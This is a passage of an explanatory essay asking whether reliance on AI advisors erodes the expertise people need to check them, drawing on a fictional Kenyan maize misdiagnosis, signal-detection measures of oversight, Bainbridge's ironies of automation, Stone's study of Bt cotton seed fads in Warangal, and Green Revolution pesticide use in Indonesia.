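# Does reliance on AI advisors erode the human expertise needed to check them?

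## What does a person need in order to check an advisor?

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends an action, which a person then takes or rejects. Doctors use such systems when they read scans, programmers when they review code, and farmers when they decide what to plant or spray. The organization that provides an AI advisor (its deployer) usually leaves the final decision to the user and relies on the user's knowledge of the work to catch mistakes. Some laws rest on the same assumption, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how people keep that competence once AI performs the routine work.

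Whether following advice erodes the knowledge needed to judge it is an old question. Engineers raised it about control rooms and cockpits. The problem also has a long history in farming, where governments, charities and seed companies advised farmers for generations before AI systems did.

Suppose a farmer in Kenya finds ragged holes in the leaves of her maize and sends a photo of one leaf to an AI advisor on her phone. Within seconds, it misidentifies the pest as fall armyworm and recommends an insecticide and a dose. Fall armyworm, a caterpillar from the Americas that reached sub-Saharan Africa in 2016, does make holes like these, but her plants have stem borers. These caterpillars tunnel into the stalk, where little of a spray on the leaves will reach them. She sprays the insecticide and loses both the money she spent on it and part of her crop.

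The farmer is fictional, but the mistake is ordinary and the software resembles a real system. Farm Radio International's *Fall armyworm*, a briefing for broadcasters, warns that farmers can mistake the pest for African armyworm, bollworm or maize stem borer. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026) prints a sample output for a maize plant, with the label "fall armyworm", a severity of "moderate" and an estimated damage area of 30 percent. The output also includes a request for another photograph, a close-up of the inside of the whorl (the funnel of young leaves at the top of the plant), to confirm that the caterpillars are there and have the right markings, which is roughly the check the farmer skipped.

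### Where the advice comes from

Before phones, a farmer with this problem might have asked an extension service, which brings agricultural advice to farmers through visits, classes, radio or phone. In Kenya, the Ministry of Agriculture employs extension agents, but *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports between 1,000 and 5,000 farmers for each agent, against a recommended 400. To reach more farmers, the service picks experienced "lead farmers", who each pass information on to 15 to 30 others. Extension also varies in how much it tries to teach. An agent may simply name a product, or may run a farmer field school, a season-long group course in which farmers observe and experiment in a field before deciding what to do. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization wrote a guide for such schools, *Integrated management of the Fall Armyworm on maize* (2018), which includes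 field exercises on this pest.

AI farm advisors are largely meant to make up for the missing agents. In a typical one, Farmer.Chat from the nonprofit Digital Green, a farmer sends a text, voice note or picture through a messaging app. Software turns speech into text and translates it into English, because Singh and colleagues found that the language model answered worse when it worked directly in the farmer's language. The model identifies the farmer's question and breaks it into smaller queries. A search then finds matching passages in a library of vetted documents, such as crop guidelines, research papers and lists of banned chemicals, and the model writes an answer from the best of them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software translates the answer back into the farmer's language and can read it aloud. Farmer.Chat relies on an outside service, Plantix, for disease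 diagnosis.

Tying the model to vetted text should guard against invented doses, but it does little to prevent a wrong diagnosis of the maize leaf. If the damage is misdiagnosed as armyworm, the search will retrieve sound guidance on armyworm, and the model will turn it into a fluent answer to the wrong problem. *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (2025) tested general-purpose models on photographs of crop disease, pests and damage, and recommended them as assistive components within constrained systems. Newer models probably do better, but a photograph of a leaf doesn't show the inside of the stalk, however good the model is.

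### What the farmer would need

A farmer checking a phone's diagnosis of fall armyworm would need to know what the pest looks like. Agroberichten Buitenland's *Fall armyworm* (2018) describes four dark spots in a square near the tail and a pale upside-down Y on a dark head. The cotton bollworm has similar spots, but its head is usually paler. According to icipe's *Fall Armyworm (Spodoptera frugiperda)* (2021), armyworms also leave a lot of moist, sawdust-like droppings around the whorl and pupate in the soil, while stem borers pupate inside the stem. A pupa inside a stem is therefore good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

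Studies differ on how well farmers can identify fall armyworm. *Spread and impact of fall armyworm* reports that in group discussions in 121 Kenyan communities, 82 percent of participants picked it out from pictures of three insects. That is encouraging, but the test was easier than identifying the pest in a field, because participants saw each caterpillar next to its damage and knew that one of the three was the armyworm. In Punjab, *Farmers’ Perception of Fall Armyworm (Spodoptera frugiperda) as an Invasive Pest* found that only a few maize growers were good at identifying it. *A highly-simplified and inexpensive MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry sample-preparation method*, a paper on identifying organisms in the laboratory, notes that telling the larvae from stem borers by eye takes entomological experience and is practical only in the later stages of growth.

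A farmer's knowledge doesn't help her check an advisor if she doesn't go and look at the plant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates access to the relevant cues from the ability to notice them and tell them apart, and says that overseeing an AI system requires both. The farmer has good access because she can pull the whorl open, which a radiologist cannot do with a scan. She needs the habit of doing so after the phone has already given her an answer.

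Making her own guess before reading that answer would also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. A farmer who has already guessed borers will at least notice if the answer is different.

A second source could settle the disagreement if it is independent of the first. Gan and Gan warn that a human reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Similarly, some extension agents in Kenya use Farmer.Chat, so an agent's advice may come from the chatbot.

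Finally, she needs to see the results of following the advice. If she opens some stalks a week after spraying and finds live borers, she learns that the diagnosis was wrong. It is too late to help this field, but she can use what she learned in the next one. Learning from one's own trials and observations is called environmental learning. Its results are noisy because pests come and go for reasons unrelated to the spray, and a farmer whose crop recovers by luck will credit the phone's advice.

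### Checking is not the same as diagnosing

To diagnose the plant herself, the farmer has to think of possible causes: armyworm, borer, bollworm, perhaps something she has never heard of. To check a diagnosis, she only has to test that one, and a single fact can be enough, such as whether the caterpillar has the Y on its head. Someone who is poor at diagnosing could therefore still be decent at checking. Economists have begun to separate the two skills in data on jobs. Gan and Gan draw on earlier work by one of them that distinguished producing an output from judging it across 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, an American database of occupations. *AI In Dental Education* likewise treats appraising an AI output as a separate competency.

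But both abilities draw on the same knowledge, and it is unclear how far one survives without the other. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a hypothetical trainee surgeon whose software classifies every fracture and proposes the operation. The trainee may get very good at verifying plans and never learn to make one. An experienced surgeon can test the software's plan against years of cases, but the trainee may have nothing to test it against. No measurements support this scenario, but the maize example suggests why it is plausible. Once the farmer has seen that there is no Y, she still has to work out what is eating her maize, so checking the advice leads her into diagnosing the problem herself.

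Two numbers describe how well someone checks an advisor. The hit rate is the share of bad recommendations that the user notices and corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of good recommendations that the user overrides. Suppose a phone app gives a farmer 100 recommendations about pests, and ten are wrong. If she corrects six of the ten and rejects nine of the 90 good ones, she has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false rejection rate of 10 percent. Her neighbour knows every pest in the district and ignores all the app's recommendations. His hit rate is 100 percent, but so is his false rejection rate, so he gets no benefit from the app.

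The hit rate alone can therefore mislead. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrow a distinction from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well people can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

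*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false rejection rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. In an example from Gan and Gan, reviewers with a *d′* of 1.645 catch 50 percent of errors if they accept a false rejection rate of 5 percent, and 78.9 percent of errors if they accept 20 percent. They know exactly as much in both cases. A warning banner that raises the hit rate may have taught users nothing except suspicion.

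Even a hit can be luck. In tests of language models as overseers, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts separately the rejections that name what was actually wrong. A farmer who refuses the armyworm spray because it costs too much has avoided the error without detecting it. (The terms vary between studies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit rate" for the share of correct advice that people accept, which is nearly the reverse.)

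### Deskilling, never-skilling and overreliance

Suppose a phone advisor mistakes borers for armyworm, and three farmers spray for armyworm without catching the error. The first, an old man, used to split stalks every season, but he stopped when he got the phone and no longer remembers what a borer's pupa looks like. His granddaughter has used the phone since she started farming and never learned. Their neighbour can tell a borer from an armyworm, but she didn't look because it was hot and the phone is usually right.

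The old man shows deskilling, the loss of a skill that a person or community once had, or the breakdown of the process that renews it. His granddaughter shows never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. The neighbour shows overreliance, accepting advice one should have rejected, whether or not any skill has been lost. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces the first two terms to the physicians Berzin and Topol, who also named mis-skilling, in which people learn something false from the tool's errors. A farmer who concludes from the phone that ragged holes always mean armyworm has been mis-skilled.

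Counting accepted errors is not enough to distinguish the three failures. To show that the old man has lost skill, a researcher needs a record of what he could do before. His granddaughter has no earlier skill to record, so she should be compared with other beginners who learned without the phone. The neighbour would pass any test taken with the phone switched off, so a researcher can detect her problem only by comparing that score with what she does when the phone is on and wrong. The failures also need different remedies, since a refresher course on pests would not help her.

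People who accept advice without checking it get less practice at checking and may eventually forget how, which leaves them little choice but to accept what they're told. This is a hypothesis about what happens over months or years, so an experiment in which people follow bad advice for an afternoon doesn't confirm it.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, gives the classic argument for expecting this loss of skill. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised control and an understanding of how the plant behaves, but automation removes the daily work that maintained both. An experienced operator can move the process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot tell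 whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own correction. Classroom teaching does not replace practice, because this kind of knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". The operator also needs more skill than usual when taking over, because something unusual has gone wrong.

Bainbridge also saw that the problem might stay hidden for a while, because former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the time. The plants relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice.

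Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" for an operator to judge whether a computer's decisions are right when the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge wrote only briefly about computers that merely advise, saying that a person who follows the advice reacts more slowly and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the maize field. The farmer has days to decide, where a reactor operator may have seconds, and her task is not impossible in Bainbridge's sense, because she has the stalk itself as evidence, which the computer lacks. The part about practice applies best. If the phone names the pest every season, she has less reason to open the whorl, and her knowledge of what is inside it will fade. But a phone that keeps requesting close-ups of the whorl could leave her looking at more caterpillars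 than before. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to today's AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", but theirs is a position paper, and how quickly the ability fades, and in whom, has to be measured.

### What evidence would answer the question

Researchers would have to measure unaided performance (how well people do the task without the advisor) and the hit rate alongside the false rejection rate. They would need to measure each before and after a period of reliance, in people who used the advisor and in a comparison group who did not.

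Without a comparison group, a study can mistake the effect of some other change for the effect of AI. Fall armyworm, a maize pest, arrived in Africa in 2016. Kenyan farmers tested on their maize pests shortly before and shortly after would probably have done worse the second time, with no AI involved. The best-known medical finding, that doctors detected fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI, also lacks a comparison group.

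Without a baseline test, researchers can also mistake smaller gains for deskilling. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol for studying people who check claims with AI. After a baseline test, researchers randomly assign participants to practise with one of two AI interfaces, practise without AI, or do something unrelated. A week or two later, everyone judges new claims unaided. If the AI users score below the people who practised without AI, comparison with the baseline shows whether they lost skill or improved less. Trattner also asks researchers to report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, and cautions that a test after one week provides little evidence about effects over months.

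*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) used parts of this design. It gave 191 people an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems and then took it away for three more, while a comparison group of 163 did all 15 alone. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the study is good evidence about cause. But the unaided test followed immediately, and it measured how well people solved problems and included no wrong advice for them to catch.

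The hit rate is hard to measure because a good advisor is seldom wrong. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among verified cases. Even then, a test with 100 bad cases and 100 good ones estimates *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25, so detecting a slow decline takes large samples or long intervals between tests. Gan and Gan also suggest introducing the tool to teams in random order, so that the teams still waiting serve as the comparison.

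A study on farms could introduce an advisor to villages in random order over several seasons. Before it arrives, and again a year or two later, farmers would diagnose damaged plants without a phone. They would then judge a set of recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, without applying any to their crops. If unaided diagnosis fell relative to villages still waiting for the advisor, but *d′* (the ability to tell good recommendations from bad) did not, farmers would have lost a skill they might not need. If diagnosis stayed steady but the hit rate (the share of wrong recommendations they caught) fell, that would indicate overreliance. Erosion of the expertise needed for checking would show up as a fall in both unaided diagnosis and performance on the recommendation test, relative to the waiting villages and to the farmers' own earlier scores.

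## How can farmers lose the means of judging what they buy and plant?

Between 2003 and 2005, cotton growers in Warangal, a district of southern India, rushed to buy Bt cotton, a genetically modified seed. It carries a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton bolls. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone (2007), in *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal*, reports that Bt cotton's share of sales in local seed shops rose from 1 percent to 20 percent to 62 percent in three seasons. A packet cost about 1,600 rupees ($38), four times the price of ordinary seed. When Stone returned to the village of Gudeppad in 2005 to ask what people had planted, one farmer laughed and told him the job would be easy that summer because the whole village had planted Bt cotton.

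Monsanto, which developed the gene, credited the farmers' good judgment. Its officials said that farmers tried the seed on small plots, saw consistent benefits and planted more. Researchers had long believed that farmers adopt new technology in roughly this way. Ryan and Gross's 1943 study of hybrid maize in Iowa, which launched research on how innovations spread, found that farmers first planted the hybrid on a median of 30 percent of their maize land. If Warangal's growers had also started with part of their land, they would have been checking the seed companies' advice against their own fields. Stone concluded that they had largely stopped checking, and that the seed market had made it very hard for them to check.

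### Skill that needs renewing

Stone defines skilling as developing "the ability to perform with a technology under variable conditions". A skilled farmer knows not only that a certain cotton needs irrigation, but also what to do with it when the rains come late and the well is low. Because pests, prices, tools and neighbours keep changing, a farmer never finishes acquiring this ability. Stone therefore sees deskilling as a disruption of the learning process, which can happen even to a farmer who remembers everything she knew ten years ago.

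Farmers renew their skill partly through environmental learning, in their own fields, and partly through social learning, by copying or being taught by other farmers. Stone takes this distinction from theorists of cultural evolution, who also describe two biases in copying. People copy those with prestige, even when the prestige is unrelated to the practice, and they copy what most others do. A farmer who plants what her neighbours plant assumes that one of them had a reason for choosing it, and neither bias need do much harm as long as somebody has tested what is being copied.

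The two sorts of learning usually overlap. A farmer who harvests six quintals (600 kilograms) of cotton an acre learns more from that figure when she hears that her neighbour got four from the same seed. The problem arises when so few farmers test seeds that the others have little to copy except their neighbours' choice of seed.

Stone's later paper, *Towards a General Theory of Agricultural Knowledge Production* (2016), added didactic learning, in which outside parties instruct farmers. Stone treated it separately because the instructors have their own interests. Governments want to monitor and control, seed and chemical companies want sales, and charities want pictures and stories that show their teaching works. Learning from an AI advisor is also didactic learning, whoever deploys the advisor.

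### Three obstacles to learning from a crop

Stone identifies three conditions that make environmental learning expensive and inaccurate. All of them were present in Warangal's cotton seed market.

One is that a technology's effects are inconsistent. Insects attacked some fields and spared others nearby, at different times and with different severity each year. Access to water varied too. Even the Bt gene worked better in some hybrids than in others, and its effect began to fade about 100 days after planting. Across 341 plantings in 2003, yields averaged 7.9 quintals an acre with a standard deviation of 3.3. Those figures allow a rough calculation of how hard it was to tell a good seed from a mediocre one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of one quintal between two seeds, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about

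*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3.3² / 1² ≈ 171

fields of each. The median cotton grower planted two acres, once a year. Two plots side by side on one farm would share soil and weather and so give a clearer comparison than scattered fields do, but a single season of it would still prove little.

Farmers can also be unable to tell which seed they are testing. Some Warangal companies sold different seed under one brand name, through carelessness or fraud. Others sold the same seed under several names. A local cotton expert told Stone that Bunny, a favourite in several towns, was identical to four other products. Companies also took seeds that had gone out of favour and relaunched them under new names. The city's one government inspector visited fewer than half of the seed dealers, and the laboratory tested his samples for purity and germination but didn't check whether the box held the seed it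 named. Even a farmer who compares two brands properly learns nothing about next year's packet unless it contains the same seed.

The remaining obstacle is that the seeds on sale change too fast for farmers to learn about them. Stone surveyed 37 seed vendors in Warangal City, who had sold 125 cotton brands from 61 companies over three seasons. Of the 78 seeds they sold in 2005, only 24 had been on sale since 2003. A farmer who wanted to try a seed one year, confirm the result the next and plant it widely in the third would usually have found it gone. Farmers made this worse. Many told Stone they had picked a seed because it was new, which meant nobody had any experience of it, and the companies responded with more new names.

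Stone compares the Warangal farmer to a chef who must keep inventing dishes while someone switches the labels on the ingredients and the stove's temperature fluctuates.

### What the growers did instead

Stone's evidence comes from three household surveys between 2003 and 2005, which recorded seed choices for the crop years 2002 to 2005. The surveys grew from four villages to nine. They covered 147 cotton-growing households for the first crop year and between 409 and 591 for each later year. In each village, Stone and his collaborators drew random samples balanced by how much land people owned. Stone also did 24 long interviews and about 45 weeks of fieldwork.

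In 2003, before Bt cotton took off, 59 percent of the seeds that households chose were ones they had never planted before. When households tried a new seed, 70 percent of them planted it on all their cotton land and fewer than 15 percent limited it to half or less, so few were testing it on a small scale. The median share of land given to a new seed was 100 percent, compared with 30 percent in Iowa.

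Growers also knew little about the seed they planted. When asked about the seed they had planted most, 45 percent said they didn't know how much water it would need, and 38 percent didn't know whether it resisted any pests. They were more confident about boll size, the trait they talked about most. But when Stone asked growers of the most popular Bt seed, RCH-2-Bt, what size to expect, only 44 percent of the 280 who said they knew gave the right answer, medium. Farmers sort bolls into small, medium and large, so random guesses would have been right a third of the time.

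Farmers relied on social learning instead. In 2003 a marketer for Nath Seeds who had grown up in the village of Gudeppad gave a respected farmer there a free box of a new seed, Chitra. The farmer planted it beside four other brands. Chitra yielded about 15 quintals an acre, three of the others about 14 and the last about 10. The marketer brought other growers to see the field, and the next year Chitra was the most popular seed in the village. Of the 25 Chitra growers who gave Stone a main reason for choosing it, 16 named that one farmer. Nobody Stone interviewed could describe what they had seen in his field beyond a good yield, and visitors could not have seen a one-quintal advantage anyway. By 2005 Chitra had almost disappeared from Gudeppad.

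In the village of Kalleda, a seed called Gemini became popular and then lost favor in the same way. Scratch cards with prizes helped sell it, as did a shopkeeper who earned a high margin on it. Only two of the 12 Gemini growers Stone interviewed had ever seen it growing.

Stone's findings make it hard to attribute these choices to farmers' knowledge of the seeds. Chitra was the most popular seed in Gudeppad, but hardly any farmers chose it in Oorugonda, three kilometres away, where the soil, weather and shops were the same. Ganesh had Gudeppad's best average yield in 2003, yet most of its growers dropped it the next year. Even in 2005, when the whole district rushed to RCH-2-Bt, several growers gave Stone the familiar reason that others were buying it.

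Saireddipally, a village settled by prosperous and better-educated migrants from the coast, was an exception. Its farmers changed their favourite seeds more gradually and were somewhat more likely to try new seed on part of their land. The evidence is thin, since only 14 households there planted a new seed in 2003, but it suggests that experienced growers could do some testing even in a market this chaotic.

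### Hybrid corn, and why a farmer is not a factory worker

Stone was building on the work of the historian Deborah Fitzgerald, who argued in 1993 that hybrid corn had deskilled American farmers. Before hybrids, farmers chose ears from their own crop and planted the kernels the next year. Seed companies make a hybrid by crossing inbred lines, and the vigour of the cross lasts one generation, so farmers who replant the harvest get a poorer crop. They have to buy seed every year, and they can't work out its parentage by looking at it. Fitzgerald wrote that "where open-pollinates were transparent, hybrids were opaque". She quotes a 1936 catalogue in which a seed company used this to sell its brand: "You may not know which strain to order. Just order FUNK'S HYBRID CORN."

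The skill that hybrids displaced may have done little to raise yields. According to USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Improving Corn*, farmers entered their finest ears in fairs, mistakenly believing that prizewinners would pass on their superiority and so improve yields. Hybrids did raise yields. Curry notes in *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* (2022) that hybrids covered nearly all of the Corn Belt by the end of the 1930s and the whole country by 1960, and that yields more than doubled over the period, with about half of the increase credited to breeders.

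*Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936, and that a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture explains the early switch better than farmers' own observations do. Wallace ran the department at the time, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it. If the paper is right, this classic example of farmers weighing an innovation for themselves was partly didactic learning from an interested party. Both accounts could be true, because a farmer persuaded by a campaign to try a seed on 30 percent of her land can still judge the result.

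In 1970 a fungus swept through American corn and caused losses of more than a billion dollars. It spread so widely because companies had bred the same genetic trait, which made hybrids cheaper to produce, into much of the country's seed. According to Curry, the activist Pat Mooney argued that the many brand names had hidden this uniformity from farmers.

Fitzgerald took the word "deskilling" from Harry Braverman, who used it in 1974 for the way factory owners split skilled trades into simple tasks so they could hire cheaper workers. Stone thinks farming differs from such work in one important way. A slaughterhouse worker can do the job without being able to tell a sirloin from a filet, because someone else has organized the work that way. But a farmer who can't tell one cotton seed from another must still choose one, and she bears the loss if she chooses badly. Someone who consults an AI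 advisor but makes the final decision is in much the same position as the farmer.

Stone says that American corn growers don't count as deskilled on this definition. They gave up breeding, which they no longer needed, but they could still judge and choose among seeds that were fairly recognizable, consistent and slow to change. He finds that the seeds of the Green Revolution mostly didn't deskill farmers either, although the pesticides that came with the new rice did.

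### Had Warangal's farmers lost anything?

*Current Anthropology* printed Stone's article with comments from other scholars, several of whom doubted his diagnosis. Stephen Brush, who studies traditional farming, was "not entirely convinced" that Bt cotton and the seed vendors had deskilled anyone. He argued that Warangal's farmers had been absorbing new technology for generations and might in time learn to demand better information from seed companies. He asked whether a modern Corn Belt farmer, who has to understand futures markets and loans, knows less than a grandfather who saved seed. He also pointed out that even with experiments and statistics, crop scientists struggle to explain why one variety outyields another.

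Two other commentators, David Cleveland and Pierre-Benoit Joly, suggested that the seeds might have been so alike that copying a neighbour was a sensible way to save effort. Stone replied that buyers stay loyal to brands of toothpaste that hardly differ, so similarity alone would not produce fads. He also argued, more convincingly, that the seeds did differ. In 2004 a bacterial disease ravaged some brands and spared others, and mislabelled seed could fail completely.

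The hardest objection to answer is that these farmers may never have had the skill to judge cotton seed. Stone acknowledges that he has no earlier record of how growers in this region chose it. Elderly farmers told him about a handful of local varieties that they used to replant, often among pulses and without pesticides. That is some evidence that they once knew their seed, but nobody tested how well they chose it. Robert Tripp, who had worked with Stone on the surveys, warned against urging farmers "to rediscover skills they may never have had". Most of the district's farmers had taken up hybrid cotton only in the early 1990s. Many of them may be better described as never-skilled in that crop, because they first grew it in a market where nobody could learn it properly. Stone doesn't think newness explains much, since farmers elsewhere have mastered unfamiliar crops. He cites the Kofyar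 of Nigeria, who moved to new land and became expert growers of yams, which they had not planted at home.

So the surveys are strong evidence that growers weren't testing seed and knew little about it, but weaker evidence that they used to do better. The difference may matter little for checking advice, because a grower who never learned to judge seed is as exposed to a bad recommendation as one who forgot how.

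### The same gene in Gujarat

Bt cotton did not start whatever loss occurred in Warangal. Stone says explicitly that the fads came first, and he blames hybrid seed, insecticides, a badly regulated market and the local prestige of new products. Evidence from Gujarat, in western India, supports his view. An illegal Bt hybrid called Navbharat-151 appeared there around 1999 and did very well. The government banned it after the 2001 season, but the parent lines had already reached farmers, many of whom began making their own crosses. By one estimate, illicit seed covered as much as 80 percent of the state's cotton fields by 2003.

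These growers helped produce the seed they planted. They could also buy seed loose, which made small trials easier than in Warangal, where seed came in one-acre packets. Esha Shah, who did fieldwork in Gujarat, reported in a comment on Stone's article that seed-producing farmers had tested several local female lines for three or four seasons before choosing one. Stone calls this reskilling.

Shah was less optimistic because the farmers who experimented were historically powerful landowners, while lower-caste tenants did much of the skilled work in the fields. Girls aged 10 to 14 did the delicate cross-pollination, and their employers paid them badly and often beat them. A district's farmers can regain control of their seed while most of the people who work the land gain none.

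Another commentator, Ronald Herring, thought Gujarat was evidence against Stone's theory, because hybrid cotton began there and its farmers had been exposed to the supposed cause of deskilling the longest. But the comparison fits the theory well enough if deskilling results from how a market supplies a technology, and would be hard to explain if hybrids or genetic modification caused it by themselves.

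### Better harvests without better judgment

Stone went back to four of the Warangal villages after nearly everyone had switched to Bt cotton, and *Field versus Farm in Warangal* (Stone, 2010) compares the 2003 and 2007 seasons. Yields rose 18 percent, from 19.7 to 23.3 quintals a hectare, and insecticide sprayings fell 55 percent, from 10.4 a season to 4.7. Yields rose most, by more than half, in the two villages with the poorest access to information.

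Stone had no comparison group because everyone had switched to Bt seed, and cotton yields across the state had begun to recover from a long slump four years before that seed arrived. Some of the 18 percent rise in yields may therefore have had other causes. The fall in spraying is easier to credit to the Bt gene, because it kills the insects that farmers had sprayed against most.

Farmers showed no sign of becoming better at choosing seed in the meantime. By 2008 India had 281 branded Bt hybrids containing four different versions of the technology, and none of the Warangal farmers or vendors Stone interviewed that year understood that there were four. The fad for RCH-2-Bt had ended, and neither group could tell him why. A new seed, Mallika-Bt, had replaced it, and 88 percent of households buying cotton seed bought at least one box. Most said that others were buying it. A year later, in a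 small survey of two villages, the figure was down to 49 percent.

A gene that protects a crop works even if the farmer has never heard of it, so harvests can improve without any improvement in the farmer's judgment. The same could happen with an AI advisor that is usually right. If its users had higher yields, a researcher still couldn't tell from those yields whether the users could spot a mistake.

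Stone worries that such gains hide a weakness. Aphids and other sap-sucking insects, which the Bt gene doesn't kill, were spreading by 2007, and 99 percent of households sprayed against them at least once. A new set of insecticides sold under many names was already confusing farmers. Stone expects each new product to relieve the latest symptom and make the underlying problem worse. Data from four villages at two points in time can't confirm this forecast.

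### Skills that move elsewhere

A 2025 special issue of the journal *Outlook on Agriculture* took up the argument, with Stone as keynote author. Its editors, Glover and Sumberg (2025), in *Special issue*, object to describing the change as a simple net loss, since people lose some skills and gain others whenever technology changes. They also dispute the idea that skill is a stock each person carries. One contributor, Thomas Daum, describes farming skill as spread across networks of people and devices, including robots and algorithms, and thinks the question is whether farmers gain or lose power in the network. Andrew Flachs and colleagues, and separately Trent Brown, tie skills to the places and economies that produce them, so that people learn different things on a plantation than on a family farm.

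McLellan and Eyre argue that agricultural researchers also deskill their own field staff by writing protocols that leave as little as possible to human discretion, because they believe mechanical data collection is more rigorous.

Farmers can do well after handing a skill to specialists, as American corn growers did with breeding. But they need access to someone who has that skill. In Warangal, shopkeepers often knew little about the seeds they sold, the inspector didn't test the seeds' identity, and the state offered almost no extension service, so the ability to judge cotton seed had not passed from farmers to anyone they could consult. When farmers rely on an outside expert or a machine instead, they still need some way to tell whether the advice is any good.

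### Would an AI advisor add to the obstacles?

Stone developed his three obstacles by studying seeds and sprays, so applying them to AI advisors is inference.

An AI advisor plausibly shares all three. Its effects are inconsistent because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days or when the farmer words it differently, and speech recognition and translation add further variation. Weather and pests also make it hard to tell how well the advice worked, as they do with seed. The product can be unrecognizable because a deployer can replace the model or the documents behind it while keeping the same name and icon, much as a Warangal company could put different seed in the same packet. Two apps with different names may also run on the same model. If the app doesn't show its sources, the farmer can't tell whether a recommendation came from a ministry's guidelines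 or a pesticide maker's leaflet. The advisor can also change quickly. A deployer may update the model several times between one harvest and the next, so the advisor may have changed by the time a farmer has evidence about the advice she followed at planting.

An AI advisor could also reduce some of these obstacles, most obviously the noise in a single farm's results. No cotton grower can compare 171 fields of one seed with 171 of another, but a deployer could if it collected honest harvest records from thousands of users. The deployer could also warn farmers that a new brand was last year's seed under another name, provided someone had tested the seed. If it kept one version of the advisor in service for a whole season and announced changes, farmers would have a stable system to learn about.

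Stone was sceptical when a commentator raised the possibility of using information technology in Warangal. A scheme was already connecting cotton growers there with experts in Hyderabad over the internet. He doubted that anyone in Hyderabad knew how to farm successfully in Warangal's conditions, or which of the 134 cotton seeds then on sale a farmer should plant. An AI advisor that draws only on those experts' documents would lack the same knowledge. Pooled harvest records could supply some of it.

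Stone did think that electronic advice could help with market prices or an unfamiliar crop disease. A farmer can also check such advice fairly quickly, by asking a trader or opening a maize whorl to look for caterpillars. Advice about which seed to sow takes a season to test, and by then rain and insects have also affected the crop.

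## What did the Green Revolution do to farmers' control of pests and water?

Stone thought the Green Revolution's pesticides had deskilled rice farmers. The campaign began in the 1960s and aimed to raise harvests in poorer countries with new varieties of wheat and rice. These varieties had short, stout stalks that could carry heavy heads of grain without toppling. They grew best with fertilizer and carefully controlled water, and officials believed they also needed regular insecticide. Governments delivered all of this as a package, often on credit and with standard instructions for a whole region, so a farmer who accepted it was taking advice on most of the season's decisions at once.

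The Green Revolution's benefits were very large. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, compare places that gained from the new crop varieties at different times and to different degrees, and estimate that the varieties raised yields in the developing world by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. They also estimate that a ten-year delay would have reduced GDP per person in 2010 by 17 percent. In Indonesia, according to Thorburn (2015), in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, average rice yields rose from two tons a hectare to four and a half during the 1970s and 1980s. The country had been the world's largest rice importer in the 1960s, and by 1984 it grew all the rice it needed. Its pest problems arose during this period of rising yields.

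A farmer may follow bad advice because she can't tell it is bad, or because a lender or an official leaves her no choice even though she knows it is bad. Either way, the mistake goes uncorrected and her hit rate is zero. But lessons about pests would help only in the first case, which is also the only one that could be a sign of lost expertise.

### Spraying by the calendar

Indonesia's rice programme was called BIMAS, short for "mass guidance". By 1984, Thorburn reports, some 14,000 fieldworkers were visiting groups of 16 "contact farmers" every two weeks and giving them a fixed set of messages to pass on. One message was to spray insecticide on set dates as a precaution. The government paid most of the cost. The everyday Indonesian word for pesticide, *obat*, means medicine. A teaching text, Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Bahan Ajar 11 DIHT Pengendalian Kimiawi* (2020), reports that pesticide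 use on rice rose from under 1,000 tons in 1970 to 18,000 tons in 1986.

Over the same years the brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect about three millimetres long, became the country's worst rice pest. It had been so minor that the two main 1960s reference books on Asian rice pests don't include a picture of it. In large numbers it turns whole fields brown and dead. *How Rice Farmers Clean Up the Environment, Conserve Biodiversity, Raise More Food* (Kenmore, 1991) reports that in 1977 the planthopper destroyed over a million tons of Indonesian rice, enough to feed more than 2.5 million people.

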